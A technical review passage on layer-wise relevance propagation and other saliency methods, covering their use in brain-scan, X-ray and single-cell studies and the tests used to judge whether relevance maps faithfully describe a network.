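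The main check compared relevance in the hippocampus with hippocampal volume. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. The correlation was −0.56, so volume accounts for about 31% of the variation in relevance. It weakened to −0.36 with α = 2 and β = 1, and guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method, showed essentially no correlation. Even the −0.56 may overstate the connection. LRP divides up the model's score, so a patient with a higher score has more total relevance, and patients with a smaller hippocampus may score higher because of damage elsewhere.

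The same caution applies to the finding that LRP maps differed much more between patients and healthy people than gradient maps did. Healthy people have lower Alzheimer's scores, so their total relevance would be lower even if LRP distributed the score randomly across the brain. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for the maps and could not make causal claims. As a future test, they propose removing the regions that appear important and retraining the network.

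An overlapping team in Berlin ran a test of that kind on multiple sclerosis. The disease is a good subject because doctors already diagnose it partly from lesions in the brain's white matter, which show up as bright spots on MRI. *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* (Eitel, Soehler and colleagues, 2019) used scans of 76 patients and 71 healthy people from a single scanner, with 15%, or just over 20 people, held out for testing. A network trained on the rest had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients and on healthy people) of 71%. Training it first on 921 ADNI scans, to recognise Alzheimer's disease, raised this to 87%. A much simpler model that used only the total volume of lesions reached 88%.

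In the maps the team made for this network with the epsilon rule, lesions received a disproportionate share of the positive relevance. They made up 0.41% of the image volume in the training data but received about 5% of the positive relevance in the test scans, and almost 10% in patients. Still, most of the relevance was elsewhere, including in the thalamus, which the disease affects early. The network also treated lesions differently depending on their location, so it wasn't simply counting them. Lesions around the rear of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, received positive relevance, while those near the front of the ventricles or away from them often received none or counted against the diagnosis.

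Eitel and colleagues then filled in the lesions with the average brightness of nearby healthy-looking tissue and retrained the network. Balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 70%. The new network still detected 92% of patients, but it classified 52% of healthy people as ill. Its relevance moved away from areas that usually contain many lesions, mainly to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain.

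The fall in accuracy shows that lesions carried information that the network could not fully replace. The remaining accuracy is harder to interpret. Eitel and colleagues suggest that the network learned from subtler damage outside the lesions, and other studies have found such damage in several of the regions highlighted. But the patients were also on average five years older than the healthy people, and age changes the brain. The filling may also have left unnaturally smooth patches, which would be more common in patients. Because the team trained a new network on the filled scans, the experiment shows what a network could learn without lesions, which may differ from what the original network learned with them.

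The team also made maps by multiplying each input by its gradient, and the results were very similar. The similarity adds little reassurance, because the epsilon rule with a very small ε is a closely related calculation.

### Looking for new signs of disease

Researchers have also used relevance maps to look for signs that doctors don't use. In *Data-driven identification of diagnostically useful extrastriatal signal in dopamine transporter SPECT*, Nazari, Kluge and colleagues (2021) studied a scan that helps diagnose Parkinson's disease and similar disorders. The patient receives a radioactive tracer that binds to dopamine transporters, proteins that these diseases deplete in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Doctors usually look only at the striatum, and the team wanted to know whether the rest of the brain contained useful information.

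They collected 1,306 scans from routine care and trained separate networks on the full image, the striatum only, and the image with the striatum cut out. On 300 test scans, the networks' accuracy was 97.0%, 95.7% and 69.3%, respectively. The maps for the full-image network showed the most relevance in the striatum, extending into the neighbouring insula, thalamus and amygdala. The maps for the network without the striatum also highlighted the insula, along with parts of the frontal and temporal lobes and the pons, in the brainstem.

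Nazari and colleagues checked these areas by measuring the tracer there in the scans. In the training data, scans with an abnormal striatum also had less tracer in the insula and in two of the other highlighted areas, but not in the pons or the upper frontal lobe. Only the difference in the insula appeared again in the test data. Tracer in the insula was a weak predictor, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

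The paper concludes that seven regions outside the striatum might improve diagnosis. The evidence for the insula is reasonable, because an earlier study that chose its regions in advance also singled it out, but the evidence for the others is weak. The full-image network beat the striatum-only network by 1.3 percentage points, or about four scans out of 300.

The labels are a further problem because they came from one experienced reader's judgement of whether the striatum looked normal, and fewer than 10% of patients had a later clinical diagnosis to check it against. The network without the striatum was therefore learning to predict how the missing striatum had looked. Doctors would mainly want help when the striatum is ambiguous, and labels based on the striatum can't show whether the insula helps in those cases.

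### The outline of the brain

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* altered the scans much more systematically. Skull-stripping software erases everything outside the brain, leaving the brain on a black background. The Graz team took 990 ADNI scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched for age and sex. They aligned every scan to a standard template and prepared eight versions of each.

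Four versions kept the skull and four removed it. Each set of four had one greyscale version and three in black and white, where every voxel above a brightness threshold became white and the rest black. The thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. With the skull removed, the lowest threshold leaves something close to a filled silhouette of the brain. The middle one also shows the ventricles, and the highest adds features of the hippocampus. All three remove the contrast between grey and white matter.

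The team trained the same small network up to 30 times on each version, using ten splits of the data and three sets of starting weights. They also tested the trained networks on 759 scans from their own hospital's studies. The table gives the mean accuracies in per cent.

| Version of the scan | ADNI, with skull | ADNI, stripped | Graz, with skull | Graz, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 71 | 82 | 72 | 73 |
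| Black and white, 13.75% | 63 | 78 | 53 | 58 |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 73 | 80 | 52 | 52 |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78 | 82 | 70 | 68 |

Removing the skull from greyscale ADNI scans raised accuracy from 71% to 82%. Converting the skull-stripped scans to black and white then lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and by almost nothing at the highest threshold.

The team made maps with α = 1 and β = 0. On skull-stripped scans, most of the relevance lay along the edge of the brain. The maps from stripped greyscale scans resembled those from stripped black-and-white scans (correlations between 0.51 and 0.58) but had little in common with those from greyscale scans that kept the skull (correlation 0.13). This suggested that the networks relied on the brain's outline and volume, and hardly at all on tissue texture.

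The altered scans showed only that shape, without any grey-white contrast, is enough for an accuracy of about 80%. They don't prove that the greyscale network ignored the contrast, because every version had a newly trained network, as in the multiple sclerosis study, and a network without access to one cue may learn to make more use of another. The maps and accuracies together make it likely that the greyscale network relied on shape. A test closer to pasting the tag onto the Ferrari would be to keep that network fixed, move the edge of a healthy person's brain inward by a voxel or two, and see whether the answer changes.

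The paper calls the reliance on the outline a shortcut and a Clever Hans effect, but the outline also carries real information about the disease, because Alzheimer's shrinks the brain. An earlier study from the same group, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022), fitted a logistic regression to only the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles, and reached a balanced accuracy of 82%. The ADNI scans that kept the skull had no artificial edge around the brain, so the 78% accuracy on them at the highest threshold also suggests that much of the useful shape information is anatomical.

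The results on the Graz scans are the best evidence for an artifact. Skull stripping had given the greyscale network an advantage of more than 10 points on ADNI scans, but this almost disappeared on the Graz scans. The networks trained on stripped scans at the two lower thresholds fell close to chance. Although the ADNI and Graz scans were prepared identically, their brain volumes differed systematically after stripping, but not when the skull was kept. The software had apparently drawn the edge of the brain differently in the two collections, so a network that had learned what volume to expect from ADNI would misjudge scans from Graz.

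But this offset can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on scans that still included the skull also fell from 73% to 52% at the middle threshold. The Graz patients and healthy people came from two different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

The outline probably reflects both real shrinkage and errors by the software that draws it, and those errors vary between collections. The maps can't separate the two, because relevance along the edge looks the same in either case. The horse tag is an imperfect comparison, since a tag has nothing to do with horses. For a developer who wants a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease beyond the loss of volume, the outline is a shortcut. A clinic that only wants a measure of shrinkage could accept it in principle, but it could also measure the volumes directly and use an easily read regression.

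### Retraining a network with its own maps

Tinauer and colleagues had already tried to correct this behaviour in 2022 by including the relevance map in the training. They had 264 scans of 128 patients and 378 scans of 290 healthy people, all from the same scanner model. In an ordinary network, relevance often fell outside the brain or reflected its overall volume. Their method, called Graz+, calculates a relevance map at every training step and rewards the network for relevance inside the brain:

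loss = classification error − Σ_i m_i R_i

Here R_i is the relevance of voxel i, and m_i is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. Since the total relevance is fixed for a given output, more relevance inside the brain means less outside. The network receives the whole scan and has to learn not to rely on the skull.

Graz+ had the best balanced accuracy however the team aligned the scans:

| Alignment to the template | Ordinary, with skull | Ordinary, stripped | Graz+ |
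|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| Non-linear | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

The maps also changed, with the Graz+ networks concentrating relevance in deep tissue next to the ventricles instead of spreading it over the brain's outline.

The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. The team divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, without a separate test set, and chose the ordinary networks by accuracy on the same held-out data. The best result varied by about 6 points between the parts, while its lead over the regression on three volumes was only 4 points. Graz+ also needs testing on scans from elsewhere, because networks trained on stripped scans were later found to lose their advantage on another collection.

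The new maps also aren't independent evidence that the network now works properly. The training rewarded relevance inside the brain, so finding it there shows only that the training changed the maps. The network might still be using the skull in ways that this LRP rule doesn't detect. Measuring accuracy on new scans, or editing the skull and checking whether the output changes, would give better evidence.

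*Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* presents ISNet, a network trained with LRP to reduce the influence of the image background. In three experiments, artificial cues planted in the background did not affect ISNet's decisions. This is stronger evidence than a change in the relevance maps, because the researchers knew where the cues were and could measure their effect on the output. ISNet also performed best among the models compared on COVID-19 and tuberculosis chest X-rays from outside sources.

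A simpler approach is to erase the background before classification. Bassi and Attux (2022), in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, used one network to find the lungs and another to classify what remained. They worried about background cues because their COVID-19 training images came from a different collection from the pneumonia and healthy images. On 150 X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, they estimated an accuracy of 76.1% with the background erased and 71.7% with it left in, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. They also compared the relevance maps with radiologists' severity scores for six zones of the lungs, and found the most relevance where the radiologists had seen strong signs of COVID-19. The outside test did not fully remove the problem of mixed sources, because its COVID-19 images all came from Hannover and the others from Stanford.

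Erasing the background seems to have helped a little with X-rays, but in the Alzheimer's study it left an edge that the networks could learn from.

### Medical text and single cells

LRP can also assign relevance to words. Pandey, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Extraction of radiographic findings from unstructured thoracoabdominal computed tomography reports*, trained a network to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, in the text of radiologists' CT reports. A cardiologist labelled 1,560 reports, and the network's average AUC was 0.97 on the 312 held out for testing. The paper uses LRP to colour the words that supported or opposed a finding, but it gives only a few examples and doesn't test them by deleting or replacing words. The examples show little more than that LRP can produce readable output from clinical text.

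Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) put LRP to a more demanding test in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They studied large models trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. These are research models rather than diagnostic tools. In the first experiment, the team used the models to identify types of blood and brain cells, and used LRP to rank genes by their relevance to each prediction. Genes that biologists use as markers of a cell type ranked much higher by relevance than by activity alone. For subtypes of blood cells, these markers also ranked higher when the prediction was correct than when it was wrong.

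One family of models, Cell2Sentence, receives genes as a list ordered from most to least active, and relevance was concentrated near the top of the list. The genes there may matter for their biology, or the model may give more weight to early positions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say that relevance maps alone can't show which explanation is right. Reordering the list would separate the two, but it would also give the model an input unlike those it was trained on.

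Their second experiment used simulated cells with 128 genes, so the team knew which genes regulated which others. They trained a model to predict what happens when one gene is artificially altered, and used LRP to measure how much the alteration contributed to each predicted change. Predictions were generally better for alterations that received a larger share of the relevance, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation fell to 0.67 after the team adjusted for simple properties of the predictions, so relevance added some information about reliability beyond what the output already showed.

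LRP was less useful for discovering which genes regulate which. The model's predicted changes alone, without any explanation method, recovered the true connections about as well as relevance from the alteration did. A second LRP score, which traced predictions back to the gene's activity before the alteration, identified direct connections somewhat better than chance but did not indicate whether they increased or decreased activity.

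The team also simulated a realistic audit, in which a researcher knows the regulators of only the few genes that respond most strongly. The LRP scores easily beat two common random controls but did no better than a stricter one, in which the team rewired the network at random while keeping each gene's number of incoming and outgoing connections. The scores had picked out genes that respond strongly to alterations, but not the ones that the altered gene regulates directly.

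## When does a relevance map misdescribe the network?

A relevance map misdescribes the network if the inputs with the most relevance are not the ones the output depends on. Conservation does little to prevent this, because a score can be divided among the inputs in infinitely many ways that add up to the same total. You et al. show that a single LRP rule can produce two such divisions for the same function and inputs.

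### One function, two maps

The paper's example is the function y = x1 · x2 · x3 with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives y = 24. A program multiplies two numbers at a time, so it has to multiply one pair first. AttnLRP's rule splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. If the program multiplies x1 by x2 first and then multiplies the result by x3, the backward pass gives 12 to x3 and 12 to x1 · x2, which is split into 6 for x1 and 6 for x2. If the program starts with x2 · x3 instead, x1 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

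| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, computed as (x1 · x2) · x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Relevance, computed as x1 · (x2 · x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both divisions conserve relevance. Setting any one input to zero makes the output zero, so by the leave-one-out measure the three inputs matter equally. An even split of 8 each would rank them correctly, but neither grouping produces it. The input with 12 gets its extra relevance from the way the multiplication is grouped.

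Implementation invariance requires that networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Leave-one-out effects meet this requirement automatically because they depend only on outputs. Earlier researchers found that LRP violates it when a programmer rearranges the ReLU functions or treats batch normalization as a separate layer. Merging batch normalization into the neighbouring layer solves the second problem. For attention, You and colleagues similarly suggest treating larger blocks as single units, but leave this to future work.

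In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between an attention layer's two multiplications prevents them from being regrouped directly. To see whether grouping matters outside a toy example, the team trained a small attention network without a softmax to read handwritten digits. They then ran it with the same weights under both groupings. The outputs were identical, but the two sets of AttnLRP maps correlated at only 0.79. Neither set agreed with the leave-one-out effects (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07).

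Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave identical maps for both versions. Its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't make a map faithful either. The experiment used one unusual network, and the size of the effect in a full transformer is unknown. If full transformers show it too, two hospitals running the same diagnostic network in different software could get the same probability for every patient but different maps.

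### Randomizing the network

Another way to check an explanation is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputes the map at each stage. If the map barely changes, it can't have depended much on the weights.

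In the other test, the team shuffled the labels before training. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, although their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The team then compared maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those explanations could not show anything about the connection between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

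Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed as the weights became random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a software bug that had exaggerated this failure in the earliest layers, but they confirmed that randomizing the last layer left the maps the same. Guided backpropagation's maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any trained network. In their Alzheimer's study, Böhle and colleagues found that LRP matched hippocampal volume more closely than guided backpropagation did, but these failures make guided backpropagation a weak baseline.

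Adebayo and colleagues' experiments bear on LRP only indirectly, through a method that multiplies each input by its gradient. LRP's epsilon rule is nearly the same as this method when ε is very small. The outline of a bird remained visible in the method's maps after the team had randomized several blocks of the network, because the method multiplies by the image itself. But the signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. An epsilon-rule map shown without its signs could therefore still look convincing after the network had lost most of its training.

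### Why positive rules can ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested LRP directly and found a more basic problem with the rule that sets α = 1 and β = 0. Under this rule, each neuron divides its relevance into shares that are never negative and add up to 1. An invented example with two neurons per layer shows what happens when this is repeated over many layers. In each layer, the first neuron sends 80% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second, and the second neuron does the reverse.

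If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, the split is 80 to 20 one layer down, then 68 to 32, then about 61 to 39. After ten layers it is 50.3 to 49.7. Starting from the second neuron gives 49.7 to 50.3. Opposite starting points produce practically the same map because each layer averages the relevance a little more.

In a real network, relevance starts at the output class, and the last few layers determine where it goes first. Sixt et al. prove that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed pattern. Once this has happened, the later layers can change the overall size of the relevance but not its distribution over the image, even though they make the final decision between classes.

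Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If the shares in the example were 150% and −50%, the difference between the two starting points would double at every layer instead of shrinking. LRP-0 allows such shares, and it did not converge in the experiments. Negative shares don't always prevent convergence, though, since the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 includes some and still converged.

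The experiments used 200 test images for each of three networks. One demonstration used a picture of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel. With α = 1 and β = 0, the maps for the two classes were almost identical. The methods that converged gave nearly the same map for the correct class as for a random one. The structural similarity between these two maps, a score that equals 1 for identical images, was very close to 1 for these methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The effect didn't require a deep network, since the rule converged almost completely even with six layers.

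The usual mixture of rules, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, helps only partly. In the team's tests on VGG-16, an image network with several fully connected layers, randomizing the weights now changed the maps, but mostly by making broad areas brighter or dimmer. The fine detail within those areas stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the mixture did not solve the problem.

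These results matter for the brain studies because Böhle and colleagues and the Graz skull-stripping study both used α = 1 and β = 0. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the Alzheimer's maps may still be usable, since local low-level features can predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. That defence is reasonable, but it means the maps may show only where the brain has features that early filters respond to, and not how those features counted for or against the diagnosis.

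The rule also tends to highlight contours, so relevance along the edge of the brain, as in the Graz maps, is weak evidence by itself that the network relied on the outline. The accuracy on the black-and-white scans is much better evidence.

A developer could test this on the network of Böhle and colleagues, which has two output neurons, by making a map for each neuron and checking whether the maps differ in more than scale. The test takes one extra backward pass.

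### Objections to the randomization tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of LRP's original developers, argue that randomization tests are a poor way to rank explanation methods. Guided backpropagation and LRP do worse than gradient methods in tests that randomize the network's weights. But when the team replaced patches of an image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient methods.

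One of their explanations is that gradients in deep networks may pass the test partly because they resemble noise. The usual score for comparing maps, structural similarity, depends on how strongly two maps vary together. Two images of unrelated random noise don't vary together, so they score close to zero, which the test counts as a pass. A method that ignored the network and produced new random noise each time would therefore do extremely well.

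Their other explanation is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either. A faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization, so the two maps should partly agree. In VGG-16, the team kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomized the rest. Outlines of faces, hats and fingers stayed relevant, and the lake, grass and skin stayed irrelevant.

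Some networks have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. When the team randomized single layers in such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the originals. If the output stays similar, the explanation should too.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the test's outcome depends on the task. It used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test. With a single object in the middle of the picture, a faithful map and an edge detector's output can look alike because the object is the only thing there.

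These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They don't explain the comparison of the cat and the spaniel, because it used one trained network with its weights intact. The two groups also studied different versions of LRP. In their VGG-16 experiment, Binder et al. used the gamma rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones, while the clearest failures in Sixt et al. came from using α = 1 and β = 0 throughout.

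The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 does well in tests that cover parts of the image, but its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of why both results can hold. A map can mark the parts of an image that affect the output and still fail to show which class they support.

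### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion tests leave the network alone and change the input. The pixel-flipping test that LRP's developers used is an early version. A typical test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by relevance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked patches, say the top 5%, and run the network again.
3. Record the new score, then replace the next 5%, and continue until none of the image is left.
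4. Plot the scores and measure the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve means the score fell early, so the most relevant patches did affect the output. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the patches in order of relevance, so a large area is better. Any network's score will fall eventually as patches are deleted, so researchers should also delete them in random order as a comparison. Many also delete the least relevant patches first, which should keep the score high for longer.

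In the two-input network worked through earlier, LRP-0 ranks x2 first, and deleting x2 takes the output from 3 to 0. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ranks x1 first, and deleting x1 takes the output only to 2. Because the deletion test depends only on the order of the inputs, it can't show whether one region deserved twice the relevance of another.

You et al. used such tests to compare AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT. Of the two datasets, SST contains single sentences from film reviews and IMDB contains whole reviews. The table includes leave-one-out itself as a way to rank the words.

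| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Most relevant deleted first (lower is better) | Least relevant deleted first (higher is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | −2.64 | 3.72 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | −3.02 | 3.73 | 6.75 |
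| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1 | −0.94 | 2.20 | 3.14 |

On SST, the better method depended on the test. CP-LRP agreed much more closely with leave-one-out and did better when the least relevant words were removed first. AttnLRP did better when the most relevant words were removed first and had a slightly larger difference between the two orders. On IMDB, CP-LRP did better on every test, though only negligibly in agreement with leave-one-out.

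More surprisingly, leave-one-out, which ranks words by their true individual effects, did far worse than either version of LRP in the deletion test on whole reviews. The likely reason is redundancy. A long review may call a film dull in five places, so removing one of them changes little, but removing all five changes the network's classification. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one word, while a deletion test measures the effect of removing many together. A map can't match both, so anyone who calls a map "faithful" needs to specify which kind of removal they mean. The same problem could arise in a brain scan, where shrinkage in one region usually comes with shrinkage in others.

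### The trouble with removing pixels

No way of removing part of an image is neutral. If a researcher paints a patch black, the network receives an image with a black square, unlike anything in its training data. The score may then fall because the patch contained important evidence or because the square itself disrupted the network's processing. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that covering part of a microscope slide with a solid colour creates artifacts that look nothing like tissue and distort the resulting explanation.

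One way to test a relevance map is to remove the highest-ranked pixels from every image, train a new network on what is left, and check whether accuracy falls further than after removing random pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, consider this one of the more defensible tests, although it takes a lot of computation. Its weakness, as in the lesion-filling experiment in multiple sclerosis, is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. If a map correctly showed that the original network relied on the hippocampus, the new network might stay accurate by learning to use the ventricles instead, and the map would fail the test even though it was correct.

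Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters in medical images. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The dataset had 1,022 single-breast scans, 116 of them for testing. The network's accuracy was a mediocre 57%, but it separated malignant scans from the rest fairly well (AUC 0.81). The team tested seven explanation methods, but not LRP.

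They removed patches in four ways. Two replaced the patch with extreme values, far darker or brighter than anything in the test scans. A third used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, made the transformer skip the patch, so no artificial value entered the calculation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

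| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, ranked first when patches were replaced with black. Grad-CAM ranked first when they were replaced with white or with the darkest value in the scan, and the two methods tied under attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The evidence that it affects first place is weak, because the same two methods led every time and the gaps between them were well within their uncertainty ranges.

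The more convincing result is that black patches made the test almost useless. With them, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, compared with 0.176 under attention masking. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, looked slightly worse than random with black patches but clearly better under attention masking, so a team that had tried only black patches could have wrongly discarded it.

Attention masking works only in transformers. The convolutional networks in the Alzheimer's and multiple sclerosis studies have no equivalent way to skip a patch, so a researcher testing their relevance maps would have to replace the patch with other values and should try several replacements.

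### A comparison that favours LRP

LRP did well when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared explanation methods to choose one for their models of gene activity in single cells. They deleted genes from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area under the curve of the model's output each time. The score is the second area minus the first, so higher is better. A random ranking scored within 0.02 of zero on all three models. Scores can be compared between methods on the same model, but not between models, because the models' outputs have different scales.

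| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights held fixed | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |

LRP had the highest score on all three models, but which of its two versions scored higher varied by model. The team used this same measure to choose the LRP rules for each model, which gives LRP an advantage because the best of several attempts tends to score well partly by luck. That can't explain much of the result, because even the worse version of LRP beat every other method on every model, although its lead over integrated gradients on the Pythia model was small.

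The team also tested the model that predicts the effect of altering a gene. When they removed the input that identifies the alteration, the correlation between predicted and true changes fell from 0.506 to 0.035. The sizes of the resulting changes in output also agreed well with the relevance LRP had assigned to that input (rank correlation 0.81). This is good evidence of faithfulness because the test compared the relevance of one well-defined input with the effect of removing it.

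The models were all transformers, and the inputs were genes. The results support LRP with these rules on these models, but they don't show that the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 works on a convolutional network applied to brain scans. Medical studies of those networks have mostly tested plausibility, by comparing relevance with anatomy or with lesions that doctors had marked.

### What the author of a map should report

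A reader can't check a map without knowing the many choices that shaped it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use this kind of explanation, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. It covers the model and the output explained, the definition of a feature, the point of comparison, the approximations, and the known failure modes. It also includes at least one randomization test, one measure of faithfulness, and one measure of stability, meaning how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Because the checklist has to suit many methods, no item specifically covers LRP's propagation rules, which matter more than almost anything on the list. A version for LRP would include the following.

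| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The architecture, weights and software, including any merged layers | Networks that compute the same function can get different maps |
| The class explained, and whether the score comes before or after the softmax | Relevance adds up to this score |
| The rule in every layer, with its α, β, γ or ε, and the treatment of pooling and biases | Changing the rule can reverse the ranking of the inputs |
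| How the author chose the rules, and on which data | Choosing by appearance favours plausible maps, and choosing by a test inflates the result of that test |
| Signs, scaling, smoothing and averaging in the display | Maps without signs can look intact after the network has lost its training |
| Maps for another class and for a randomized network | Near-identical maps suggest that the rule ignores the later layers |
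| Deletion and insertion curves, with the patch size, each replacement tried and a random order | A bad replacement can hide real differences between methods |

Binder and colleagues need only one sentence to describe their LRP rules for VGG-16: a rule for bounded pixel values in the first layer, division by squared activations in the pooling layers, the gamma rule in the convolutional layers with γ falling from 1.0 to 0.01, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. Anyone with the network could reproduce the maps from that description.

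A company that won't release its network could still publish its relevance maps as numbers instead of coloured pictures, together with the scans. A hospital that can submit scans to the company's server could then alter the highest-ranked regions, resubmit the scans, and see whether the score falls.

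## When does an accurate relevance map mislead its reader?

A relevance map shows how each part of the input contributed to a network's score. Readers often infer more, for example that the highlighted regions are linked to the disease, or that the network detected the same features a radiologist would see there. These conclusions can be wrong even if the map is perfectly faithful.

### Relevance without a link to the disease

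Suppose a scanner adds the same noise to every measurement in a scan. One measurement, x1, is the disease signal plus the noise. Another, x2, comes from a region the disease doesn't affect, so it contains only the noise. The model f = x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly. With a signal of 1 and noise of 2, x1 is 3, x2 is 2 and f is 1. LRP-0 gives x1 a relevance of 3 and x2 a relevance of −2. Both values equal the inputs' leave-one-out effects, so the map is faithful by that measure.

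LRP's developers read negative relevance as evidence against the class, but x2 contains no evidence either way. Someone who saw only x2 could do no better than guess. The same model gives these maps for three scans:

| Scan | x1 | x2 | Score | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, noise of 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Healthy, noise of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Ill, noise of −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

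x2 has the same relevance for the ill and the healthy patient if the noise is the same. In the third scan, the only positive relevance falls on the region that the disease doesn't affect.

Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. It is not associated with the outcome but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would then use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and an explanation would show age as important. A doctor could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

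Deletion tests don't expose the problem, because deleting a suppressor does make the predictions worse. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a problem with two inputs whose noise is correlated but not identical. The best classifier gives the suppressor a weight of −c·s1/s2 relative to the informative input, where c is the correlation of the noise and s1 and s2 are its standard deviations in the informative input and the suppressor. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, one of the settings in the paper, this comes to −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the input that carries all the information about the class. Pixel-flipping, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor.

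Deleting x2 alone also creates a combination of inputs that the scanner would never produce. In real scans, a change in the noise alters both x1 and x2 and leaves the score unchanged. Whether the model "uses" the noise therefore depends on whether one changes a single input or the noise that affects both.

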